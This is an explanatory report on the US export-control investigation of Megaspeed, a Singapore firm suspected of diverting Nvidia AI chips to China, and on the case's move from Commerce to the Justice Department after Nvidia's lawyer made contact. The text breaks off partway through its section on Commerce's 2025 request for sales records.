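# The US investigation of Megaspeed and its move from Commerce to the Justice Department after Nvidia's contact

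## The Megaspeed case and the rules behind it

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia's AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most capable of these chips to China, and in 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of sending them there. The following year, Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce officials about the case. Commerce's work on it stopped, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges by early December 2026. Whether Nvidia's contact caused the case to move to the Justice Department remains in dispute.

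### Where the account comes from

The public learned of the contact from one article, which Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett published in The New York Times on 9 November 2026. Other outlets repeated its account within a day, but the three cited here are not independent sources. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the article for the technology site The Next Web and says that the site had not verified the report. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) is a long extract from the article, and *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (qcp, 2026) is a forum post that reproduces its opening paragraphs.

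Swanson and Barrett attribute the central claims to unnamed "current and former government officials and others familiar with the incident". These sources could know some parts of the story much better than others. The Commerce agents who received an email from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, would know what was in it, how they reacted and when they had to stop working on the case.

It is harder to establish what Nvidia and the agents' superiors had discussed beforehand. Teter wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls at Commerce, had given Nvidia permission to approach the agents. The Slashdot extract says it is not clear what led Teter to get in touch.

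The unnamed people told the Times that officials moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it, because Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might have compromised it. By the same account, though, the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause, so its lawyers would have known the reasons first-hand. A Commerce agent would probably have heard them second-hand, and the phrase "current and former government officials" covers both lawyers and agents. The sources may also have had motives for talking. Agents who lose a case after months of work may well see interference in the loss, while a senior official has an interest in showing that the department behaved correctly, though either could still be telling the truth.

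Some of the story no longer depends on unnamed sources. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on 17 November, confirmed that Commerce began investigating in 2024, that its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, that agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and that the Justice Department afterwards took the lead in a criminal investigation. It does not mention Teter, Kessler or a pause. The departments wrote that they wanted to "address inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but they did not identify any report or error, so the statement is not a denial of the Times account. Teter himself told lawmakers that US authorities sought records on Megaspeed late in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*.

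The evidence for the contact and the pause is therefore mostly anonymous testimony. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a running log of the case, still classed the case as "Reported", the first of five stages, at the beginning of December. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) describes a phone call from Teter to Kessler, after which agents had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. Commerce has not said who gave that order.

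The investigators' work could have stopped a few weeks or a few months after Teter's email of August 2025. Swanson and Barrett wrote that it came to a halt "late last year", which would normally mean the last months of 2025, yet they also described the transfer as quick. The departments gave no month for the move, saying only that it followed the June visit. The shorter the interval between the email and the pause, the more natural it is to connect the two. US Democrats were investigating that connection by 20 November, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

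### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) uses Singapore's company register to trace its later changes of name and ownership. In March 2023 the company was renamed Megaspeed, and ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. In November 2023 Swiftdata, another Singapore company that was then about a month old, acquired all the shares. Swiftdata's sole director, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong, is also the sole director of Megaspeed.

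When Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, she found an interior design firm. Its co-founder said he had worked in the unit for more than four years and knew of neither company. The doubtful address means that the public filings are a poor guide to who runs Megaspeed, though it is not evidence of where any chips went. The same problem arises with Alice Huang's role.

Megaspeed's total assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from almost nothing to $294.3 million. Its liabilities rose over the same year from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion, so it financed nearly all of the growth with some form of credit. A Reuters profile, AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), also reports an after-tax loss of $20 million for 2024 and a cash outlay on investments of only $844,555. That outlay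 looks oddly small beside the assets, though it would fit a company that acquired its equipment through loans or leases. Auditors gave the accounts unqualified opinions, the most favourable kind, and Megaspeed has not published accounts for 2025.

Most of the money went into Nvidia hardware, if Bloomberg's figures are right. The news agency calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth between 2023 and November 2025, and later described the company as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. (The total is larger than the assets at the end of 2024 partly because it runs for almost another year.)

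Megaspeed has several reported ties to China. Bloomberg called it a spinoff of a Chinese gaming enterprise, and its customers include Chinese companies. It also had a financial link to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) described an arrangement between an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore and Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

The last of these is the business model. Malaysia's trade ministry said that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and chips and installs them in data centres it rents in the country (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Customers connect over the internet and pay for computing time. Megaspeed's website offers two of Nvidia's data-centre systems, the HGX H100 and the newer GB200 NVL72, and calls the company an Nvidia Cloud Partner.

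A customer in China can thus use a chip in Malaysia without the chip crossing a border. Many South-east Asian firms sold this service, and Washington moved to stop it only in November 2026, as Bloomberg explained in Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). The suspicion of smuggling concerns physically shipping the servers on to China, which has a different legal status. A large Chinese clientele is consistent with both remote use and smuggling, so it gives investigators a reason to look but also offers an innocent explanation for why a little-known company would need so many chips.

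Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". On 12 November 2026 it announced it had hired a US law firm to inventory its chips and check its compliance with US export rules. Singapore's police have been investigating the company separately, under Singaporean law, since at least October 2025.

### Nvidia, the two departments and the people

Nvidia, which designs the chips, matters to the investigation mainly because its sales records can help show what Megaspeed bought, directly or through others. It is also a supplier with an interest in the outcome, so a call from its lawyer could be routine or improper. Companies' lawyers do talk to investigators about cases that involve their clients, as Swanson and Barrett acknowledge, but the agents were alarmed by the mention of their superior. In the joint statement, the departments describe Megaspeed, not Nvidia, as the subject of the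 investigation. They also say that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list of firms it will not supply. That was a month after the request for records and about two months before Teter's email.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export control rules. Its agents can conduct end-use checks, visiting a buyer abroad to see whether goods are where they should be. BIS can bring administrative cases, which can end in civil penalties or a loss of export rights. Only the Justice Department, under Attorney General Todd Blanche, can bring criminal charges.

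Kessler heads BIS as under secretary. President Trump nominated him, and he reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The agents on the Megaspeed case worked under Kessler, so they had good reason to consider his name in an email from Nvidia significant. Teter was Nvidia's general counsel throughout. Jensen Huang was its chief executive during the events of 2025 and resigned on 12 November 2026, three days after the Times published its report.

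Official accounts from the US and Singapore agree that Alice Huang had a larger role at Megaspeed than its filings show, and they are better evidence than the filings. The filings list her as managing director from March to November 2023. But US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's government has said that she had been chief executive, chairwoman and one of the people who controlled the company. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. The Singapore police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations in server purchases. They did warn her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore has barred her from returning.

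### Why the chips need a licence

The US government restricts advanced AI chips because hardware that trains commercial chatbots can also be used for weapons design, intelligence work or military planning. Officials have little means of seeing what a chip computes once it is in a data centre abroad, so they control who receives it. BIS gave similar reasons for restricting a group of Chinese chip companies in a rule in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, citing their acquisition of American goods "in support of China's military modernization" and their part in the country's advanced computing industry.

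BIS controls exports mainly through licences, each of which permits a particular transaction. Most American goods leave the country without one. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. Advanced AI chips have required a licence for export to China since October 2022, although BIS has changed which chips are restricted several times.

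The licence requirement still applies after the goods leave the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, also cover re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and some transfers within a foreign country. A server that Nvidia's distributors lawfully sell to a buyer in Malaysia can still need an American licence before anyone sends it to China, and sending it without one is a form of diversion. US investigators can therefore pursue a case against a Singapore company over servers in Malaysia, but they depend on the governments of those countries for access to the evidence.

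BIS can also apply the licence requirement to a specific customer through the Entity List, which names foreign parties that nobody may send controlled US goods to without a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. It can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2024).

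BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Supplying them with any item under the regulations now requires a licence, which officials will presume they should refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were involved, or would become involved, in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place. Licensing is preventive, so a judgement of risk is enough, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove that someone broke the law. The listing is therefore evidence that four or five departments distrust Megaspeed, but it does not settle whether chips reached China.

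### The two Huangs

The Megaspeed case made front pages because on 8 November 2026 Jensen Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation, and he resigned four days later. The Times had reported in October that the US government had concluded that she was spying for China. Reuters could not verify this. Two sources told Reuters that US intelligence was still trying to establish her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security, and that the evidence so far suggested an asset, someone who shared information, more than a fully trained spy. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and gave her nothing confidential. The Chinese government calls the claims smears. As for why the case moved, the affair is at most a possible motive for Nvidia's interest in it, and there is no public evidence that it prompted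 Teter to contact Commerce.

### Dates

The last column gives the source for each event and marks the entries that depend on unnamed officials.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens its investigation; late in the year US authorities seek records on Megaspeed | US Department of Justice; Teter, in EconoTimes |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | US Department of Justice |
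| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list; US and Singaporean officials carry out an end-use check and interview Alice Huang | US Department of Justice |
| August 2025 | Teter emails the BIS agents about the case | Unnamed officials, in Stanciuc |
| October 2025 | Singapore police confirm that they are investigating Megaspeed | Liang |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request, and the case moves | Unnamed officials, in Public Trust Tracker; the departments confirm the move but give no month |
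| 8 November 2026 | Jensen Huang admits a relationship with Alice Huang | Liang |
| 9 November 2026 | The New York Times reports the contact and the pause | Slashdot |
| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia | The Straits Times |
| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish the joint statement | US Department of Justice |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | Liang |
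| 3 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that DayOne, a data-centre landlord, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix | Unnamed people, in Free Malaysia Today |

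## When chips sold abroad count as smuggled to China

Most press reports say Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling, a term the Export Administration Regulations do not define. Prosecutors who charge smuggling use a separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 554, which forbids sending goods out of the United States illegally. That statute may fit this case poorly, because a server built in Taiwan can reach Malaysia without entering the United States.

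BIS normally uses the term "diversion". When it put several Turkish companies on the Entity List, it wrote in the Federal Register that they diverted American goods to Iran "in contravention of these controls". It used broader wording for Megaspeed, which Bot Mutiny quotes as diversion "to unauthorized end uses or end users". Under that wording, someone can divert restricted chips without sending them to China, for example by passing them to an unauthorized company in Kuala Lumpur.

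### The elements of diversion

A case of diversion must involve a controlled item sent without a licence to a destination or user that requires one. To prove a crime, prosecutors must also show that the violation was wilful.

Whether a chip is a controlled item depends mainly on its performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance, or TPP, by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main control starts at a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training chatbots in 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800. The controls apply even though Taiwanese factories make the chips, because section 734.9(h) of the regulations extends American jurisdiction to foreign-made chips that are the direct product of American technology or software.

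Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes how the list of restricted chips changed. The United States restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and the United States restricted those too in late 2023. President Trump has since agreed to let vetted Chinese customers buy the H200, an improved H100, but has said he will not approve the newer Blackwell generation. Investigators therefore need to know which model went to China and when.

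Section 742.6(a)(6) requires a licence to ship these chips to China and a number of other countries. Since November 2023 it has also required one for shipments anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. (The regulations refer to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.) Under this headquarters rule, Alibaba could not have bought Blackwell servers for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, even with a guarantee that they would never leave the building.

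A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the same servers freely in 2024 and 2025, because neither Malaysia nor Singapore was among the restricted countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have changed this by introducing a worldwide licensing system from 15 May 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

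BIS can bring an administrative case against a company that mistakenly ships a restricted chip without a licence, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4819) reserves criminal punishment for people who act wilfully. Courts generally take "wilfully" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Several BIS rules use a lower standard, "knowledge". Section 772.1 defines this to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and lets BIS infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

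### Servers shipped from Malaysia to China

A company in Malaysia, whatever its nationality, breaks the re-export rules if it sends Blackwell servers to Shanghai without a licence. This was also true in 2024 and 2025.

It can be hard to establish where the servers in such a case ended up. In early 2025, Singapore had this problem in a separate fraud investigation involving servers that had been sent on to Malaysia. The minister K. Shanmugam said the question was whether Malaysia was the final destination, "which we do not know for certain at this point", according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). He also could not confirm that the servers contained Nvidia chips, only that the authorities thought they might.

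### Servers rented to a Chinese company

Renting out servers in Malaysia was generally lawful in 2024 and 2025, even to a Chinese company that could not legally have bought them, because renting involves no export, re-export or transfer of the chips. BIS had taken this view of cloud computing since it issued an advisory opinion in 2009.

Chinese companies used the opening extensively. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) cites. A year later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to deploy 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

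Megaspeed had a deal of this type with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. It runs to March 2028 and gives Apex the use of chips in overseas data centres. The details come from internal Megaspeed documents that Reuters reviewed and Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. The documents do not name the end users or show whether Chinese firms used the computing power remotely.

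BIS warned in a policy statement of 13 May 2025 that a supplier could need a licence even to rent out chips if it knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* said that remote service to China was "not necessarily illegal" but could be unlawful if done on behalf of a Chinese company.

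The phrase "on behalf of" probably comes from the headquarters rule. If a Chinese company pays for servers, specifies them and has sole use of them, the Singapore firm that holds title to them starts to look like a purchasing agent. Apex's payments bring Megaspeed fairly close to that position. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, together about three-quarters of Megaspeed's known spending on Nvidia equipment. But a supplier building capacity for one very large customer would want a deposit anyway, and Reuters could not establish which of the deals went ahead. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules.

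On 19 November 2026 BIS closed most of this opening with a new regulation, section 744.24. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is low by industry standards. About 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would reach it.

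Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several data centres, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. One of Apex's agreements with Megaspeed, worth $1.1 billion, was for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. If all the chips were in linked sites, that is at least seven times the threshold, even by the counting method most favourable to Megaspeed.

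The licence requirement also covers later changes of use, such as when a new owner takes over servers that Malaysian customers had used and rents them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that an operator who continues without a licence mainly risks losing its supply of new chips.

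BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing shipment restrictions. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS normally writes export control rules itself.

The need for a new rule on renting in 2026 suggests that renting was lawful before, but BIS does not fully concede this. In the rule, BIS makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Even if BIS is right, a prosecutor would struggle to show that an operator in 2024 knew it was breaking the law by renting out servers, when the agency's published guidance suggested that this was legal.

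### A Singapore buyer controlled from China

Since November 2023, a Singapore company with a hidden Chinese parent has needed a licence for every restricted chip it buys. Buying the chips without one would be unlawful even if they were all running openly in Malaysia.

Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation of December 2025, says that US officials were examining whether Megaspeed moved chips to China and whether the company was Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration. If they could prove Chinese ownership, they would have a case even without finding any missing chips.

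Showing that a company counts as Chinese can be hard because the rule depends on where the company has its headquarters and where its ultimate parent is located. A Singapore firm does not become Chinese because a Chinese citizen runs it or a Chinese customer finances it. It probably would if a Singaporean secretly held its shares for a Chinese company. Evidence that its real management sat in China might also make it Chinese, though a defendant could dispute what counts as a headquarters.

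Public evidence of who owns Megaspeed is suggestive at best. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, looked for Tan Yong Pong, the Singaporean director named in the company's filings, but could not establish where he was. The address of another of his companies, Monster Investment, led them to a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace a network of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. An owner who cannot be found is consistent with a nominee arrangement, but past investment does not establish that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent today. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

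### A server maker that sells to an unknown buyer

Nvidia supplies most of its data-centre chips to companies such as Dell and Super Micro, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres, sometimes through intermediaries. In 2024 and 2025 a server maker could lawfully ship to an intermediary in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, as long as the buyer had no Chinese headquarters or parent. If the intermediary later sent the servers to China, the intermediary, not the server maker, made the unlawful shipment.

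A chip maker's liability depends partly on what it knew. Section 764.2(e) forbids a company to sell or forward an item if it knows that someone has broken the regulations, or is about to, in connection with that item. BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", such as a customer who is reluctant to say what the goods are for, and expects sellers who see one to make enquiries. A maker that avoids asking may count as having known. If a customer turns out to have a Chinese parent, even a maker that didn't know can face an administrative case, because its shipment needed a licence and BIS doesn't have to prove knowledge in such cases.

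The November 2026 rule affects these sellers most directly. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A maker can no longer lawfully send servers to a Malaysian buyer before establishing who the buyer is, and officials can ask about ownership before the chips arrive.

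Megaspeed placed some of its orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker linked to China's Inspur, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters documents. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023. The headquarters rule concerns who receives the chips, so a seller's Chinese connections do not by themselves make a sale unlawful.

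### What Megaspeed bought

From June 2024 to February 2026, Megaspeed spent at least $4.8 billion on equipment with Nvidia technology in it, according to trade data that YAC News cites. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to reach a total of $4.6 billion for a somewhat different period. The two totals presumably include most of the same purchases. Bloomberg's is more useful for estimating how much space Megaspeed needed because Bloomberg also counted the chips. It found 136,000, and more than half of the imports were from the Blackwell line.

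The Reuters documents yield a much larger number, $13.3 billion, but that is the combined value of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals include customer deposits, loans, data-centre agreements and amendments to earlier deals, so the same money can appear more than once.

Customs data are better evidence of what arrived, but a total based on both Malaysian and Indonesian records could count a server twice if Megaspeed imported it into Malaysia and later moved it to Indonesia.

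Megaspeed made most of the purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden administration's licensing system was due to start. A company that feared it would soon need a permit had good reason to buy more chips than it could install.

### Comparing the purchases with data-centre space

Chips need electricity to run, and a data centre has a fixed supply of it. So a rough estimate of the power Megaspeed's chips would draw can be compared with the capacity the company is known to have rented.

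If a server with eight chips costs $350,000, then $4.8 billion would buy about 13,700 servers, or 110,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, the servers would need about 143 megawatts.

The assumed price is close to what Megaspeed paid for its newest chips. Malaysian records show that it imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025 for about $787 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. That works out at $45,000 per chip, or $359,000 for eight. But Bloomberg's totals imply an average of only $34,000 per chip across all of Megaspeed's imports, perhaps because many were older models. The price assumption thus gives too few chips, and it is better to use Bloomberg's count directly. (ByteDance's 36,000 chips, at $2.5 billion, come to almost $70,000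 each. That price may well include networking and other equipment.)

The power assumption suits the H100, since Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, but it is also low for the newer chips. M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) lists the corresponding Blackwell Ultra server at 14.5 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Correcting both assumptions raises the estimate by almost half.

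| Basis of the estimate | Chips | Power per chip | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion at $350,000 per eight-chip server | 110,000 | 1.3 kW | 143 MW |
| Bloomberg's count of chips | 136,000 | 1.3 kW | 177 MW |
| Bloomberg's count, with half the chips at the Blackwell Ultra rating | 136,000 | 1.55 kW on average | 211 MW |

None of these figures includes cooling.

The best public figure for Megaspeed's capacity is the 68.4 megawatts set aside for it in Malaysia by its landlord Bridge Data Centres, which is owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports the figure based on people familiar with a letter to Bridge's lenders. That would cover about half of the lowest estimate and a third of the highest. Bloomberg described Bridge as Megaspeed's largest site "by far", yet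 to reach those estimates the smaller sites would have had to supply between 75 and 140 megawatts in total.

They may have supplied some of it. Megaspeed had other landlords, and a data-centre directory lists Megaspeed as the operator of MSFusion, a large campus in Johor, but doesn't give its power capacity. The known capacity is a minimum, so the true gap could be much smaller than the table shows.

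A more direct comparison shows a gap that is much harder to explain by wrong assumptions about price or power. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in 2025, and the inventory details Nvidia shared with US officials showed only a few thousand Blackwell chips. Customs records suggest that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands, most of them more than six months before Bloomberg published its findings in December.

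Nvidia said the rest were in storage. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its visits had confirmed the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and had inspected separate warehouses, but it declined to say whether the number of chips there matched the number outstanding.

Storage is a reasonable explanation, but it becomes less convincing the longer the chips stay in a warehouse. Megaspeed had bought in a hurry, data centres take a long time to build, and its $1.1 billion agreement with Apex set a deadline of February 2026 for the new capacity. But Megaspeed runs a rental business, and stored chips earn nothing and lose value as Nvidia releases better ones.

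Nvidia's own count is also in doubt. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's figure for the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia's staff checked warehouses against that figure, they could have found everything on their list and still missed 50,000 chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

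A gap of this kind suggests diversion because a company that had sent chips to China would have far fewer chips at its sites than it had imported. But the gap could also exist because Megaspeed kept chips in an undisclosed warehouse or lawfully sold them to another company in Malaysia. The gap also does not identify any particular shipment. To prove diversion, investigators would need to trace specific chips to a place or company for which a licence was required. For a criminal case, they would also have to show that the people responsible knew the diversion was illegal.

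In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another cloud company, Zenlayer, had taken over all of Megaspeed's capacity. Nvidia had seen large numbers of servers there only a few months earlier, and Bloomberg could not say what had happened to them. Nvidia declined to say whether it knew of the change.

### The Shanghai data centre

Other evidence concerns a data centre in Shanghai. Bloomberg's December 2025 investigation described a Mandarin investor presentation, circulated in 2024, in which Megaspeed boasted of a very large cluster of Nvidia chips in an unnamed "specific area". Bloomberg also reported that a Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed had advertised jobs near the Shanghai site working on restricted Nvidia chips.

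Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). If the report is right, somebody almost certainly broke the export rules, because Trump had ruled out licences for Blackwell chips.

It is less clear that the chips were Megaspeed's. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300 chips to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. That does not show who bought the rack or how many companies owned it before it reached Shanghai. Alice Huang's link to the building could reflect her own business interests. The New York Times has also traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms connected with her. If each server has eight chips,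 that is about 3,200 chips, or roughly 2% of what Megaspeed imported. Most of the gap would remain unexplained even if all of them were proven to be in China.

### Megaspeed's denial

Megaspeed gave its fullest public answer on 23 December 2025, after Bloomberg's first investigation. It said the article contained "misleading information and incorrect insinuations" and that it might sue. It also said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and confirmed there was "no evidence of any violations", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The company was still relying on this statement in November 2026.

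The inspections took place, but Megaspeed overstates their results. Malaysia's ministry said it had seen no clear evidence of violations so far and invited anyone with credible information to come forward. Nvidia gave Megaspeed the strongest support, saying in November 2026 that the claims of diversion had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". BIS, whose agents took part in the June 2025 site visit, has published no such finding and has since put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

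Inspections are also limited evidence because they show only where the chips were that day. Tom's Hardware describes companies that allegedly removed chips from servers after an inspection, or set up "ghost" data centres to pass an audit and then shipped the hardware on. The inventory that Megaspeed commissioned from an American law firm in November 2026 could be more informative if it matches the serial number of every imported chip to a current location and the company lets investigators check the results.

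## What Commerce investigators did in 2024 and 2025

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. By the summer of 2025, its agents had asked Nvidia for sales records, visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, but the US government has published none of the results. The gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number anyone could find became public in December 2025.

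### How the inquiry began

In a joint statement published by the US Department of Justice, the two departments say the case began when "proactive monitoring" for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. They do not describe the activity or say in which month of 2024 the investigation began. They credit the "excellent work" of Commerce under Howard Lutnick, who became secretary in February 2025, after the investigation had begun. The statement is partly self-promotion, so it is a better source for dates than for how well the investigation went.

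Monitoring for diversion generally means looking for buyers whose orders don't fit their business. Exporters file declarations for most high-value shipments that leave the United States, and BIS can search them. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia don't produce a US declaration, so the agents may have relied more on foreign customs records, bank reports, tips or intelligence. Megaspeed could have stood out in any of these, since its assets grew about ninetyfold in 2024. Such growth is a good reason to open a file, but it could come from either a smuggling front or a start-up that has found one very large customer.

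### Official interest late in 2024

Nvidia knew of some official interest in Megaspeed well before May 2025. EconoTimes reported that Teter told lawmakers US authorities had sought records on the company in late 2024, though he did not say which authority. He was under oath, according to *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP, one of the two House committees that questioned him on 2 December.

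Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026), an article about the transcript, reports that Nvidia knew about "post-shipment verification checks" that Commerce made on Megaspeed in late 2024. These are end-use checks made after delivery. The article confirms that officials were interested in Megaspeed at that time, but not that they requested records. The checks and the request may well belong to the same episode, because an agent needs the seller's paperwork before verifying a shipment.

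Some of this early work may not have involved a visit. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the government first learned of American interest in Megaspeed in June 2025. That would be surprising if US officials had visited the company in Singapore six months earlier, though they could have gone to a site in Malaysia or worked from documents.

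Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, so Nvidia and the server makers supplied most of the chips after Nvidia knew that Commerce was checking on Megaspeed.

The 2024 query may have looked routine to Nvidia. BIS checks many foreign buyers every year, including some it has no particular reason to suspect, and there is no public evidence that it told Nvidia that year that it had opened an investigation. The Nvidia employees who handled the query may also not have passed it on. Teter testified that the sales, finance, legal and shipping departments shared responsibility for export controls and that no single executive was in charge, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters summary. He first heard of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025. But by May 2025, when Commerce asked for a broad set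 of sales records, Nvidia could hardly have thought the department's interest was routine.

### The May 2025 request for sales records

Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed". American exporters must keep export records for five years and produce them when BIS asks.

Good sales records can show which chip models a customer bought, how many, when and through whom. If the records include serial numbers, investigators can also compare them with the chips in a data centre they visit, or with a chip found in Shanghai.

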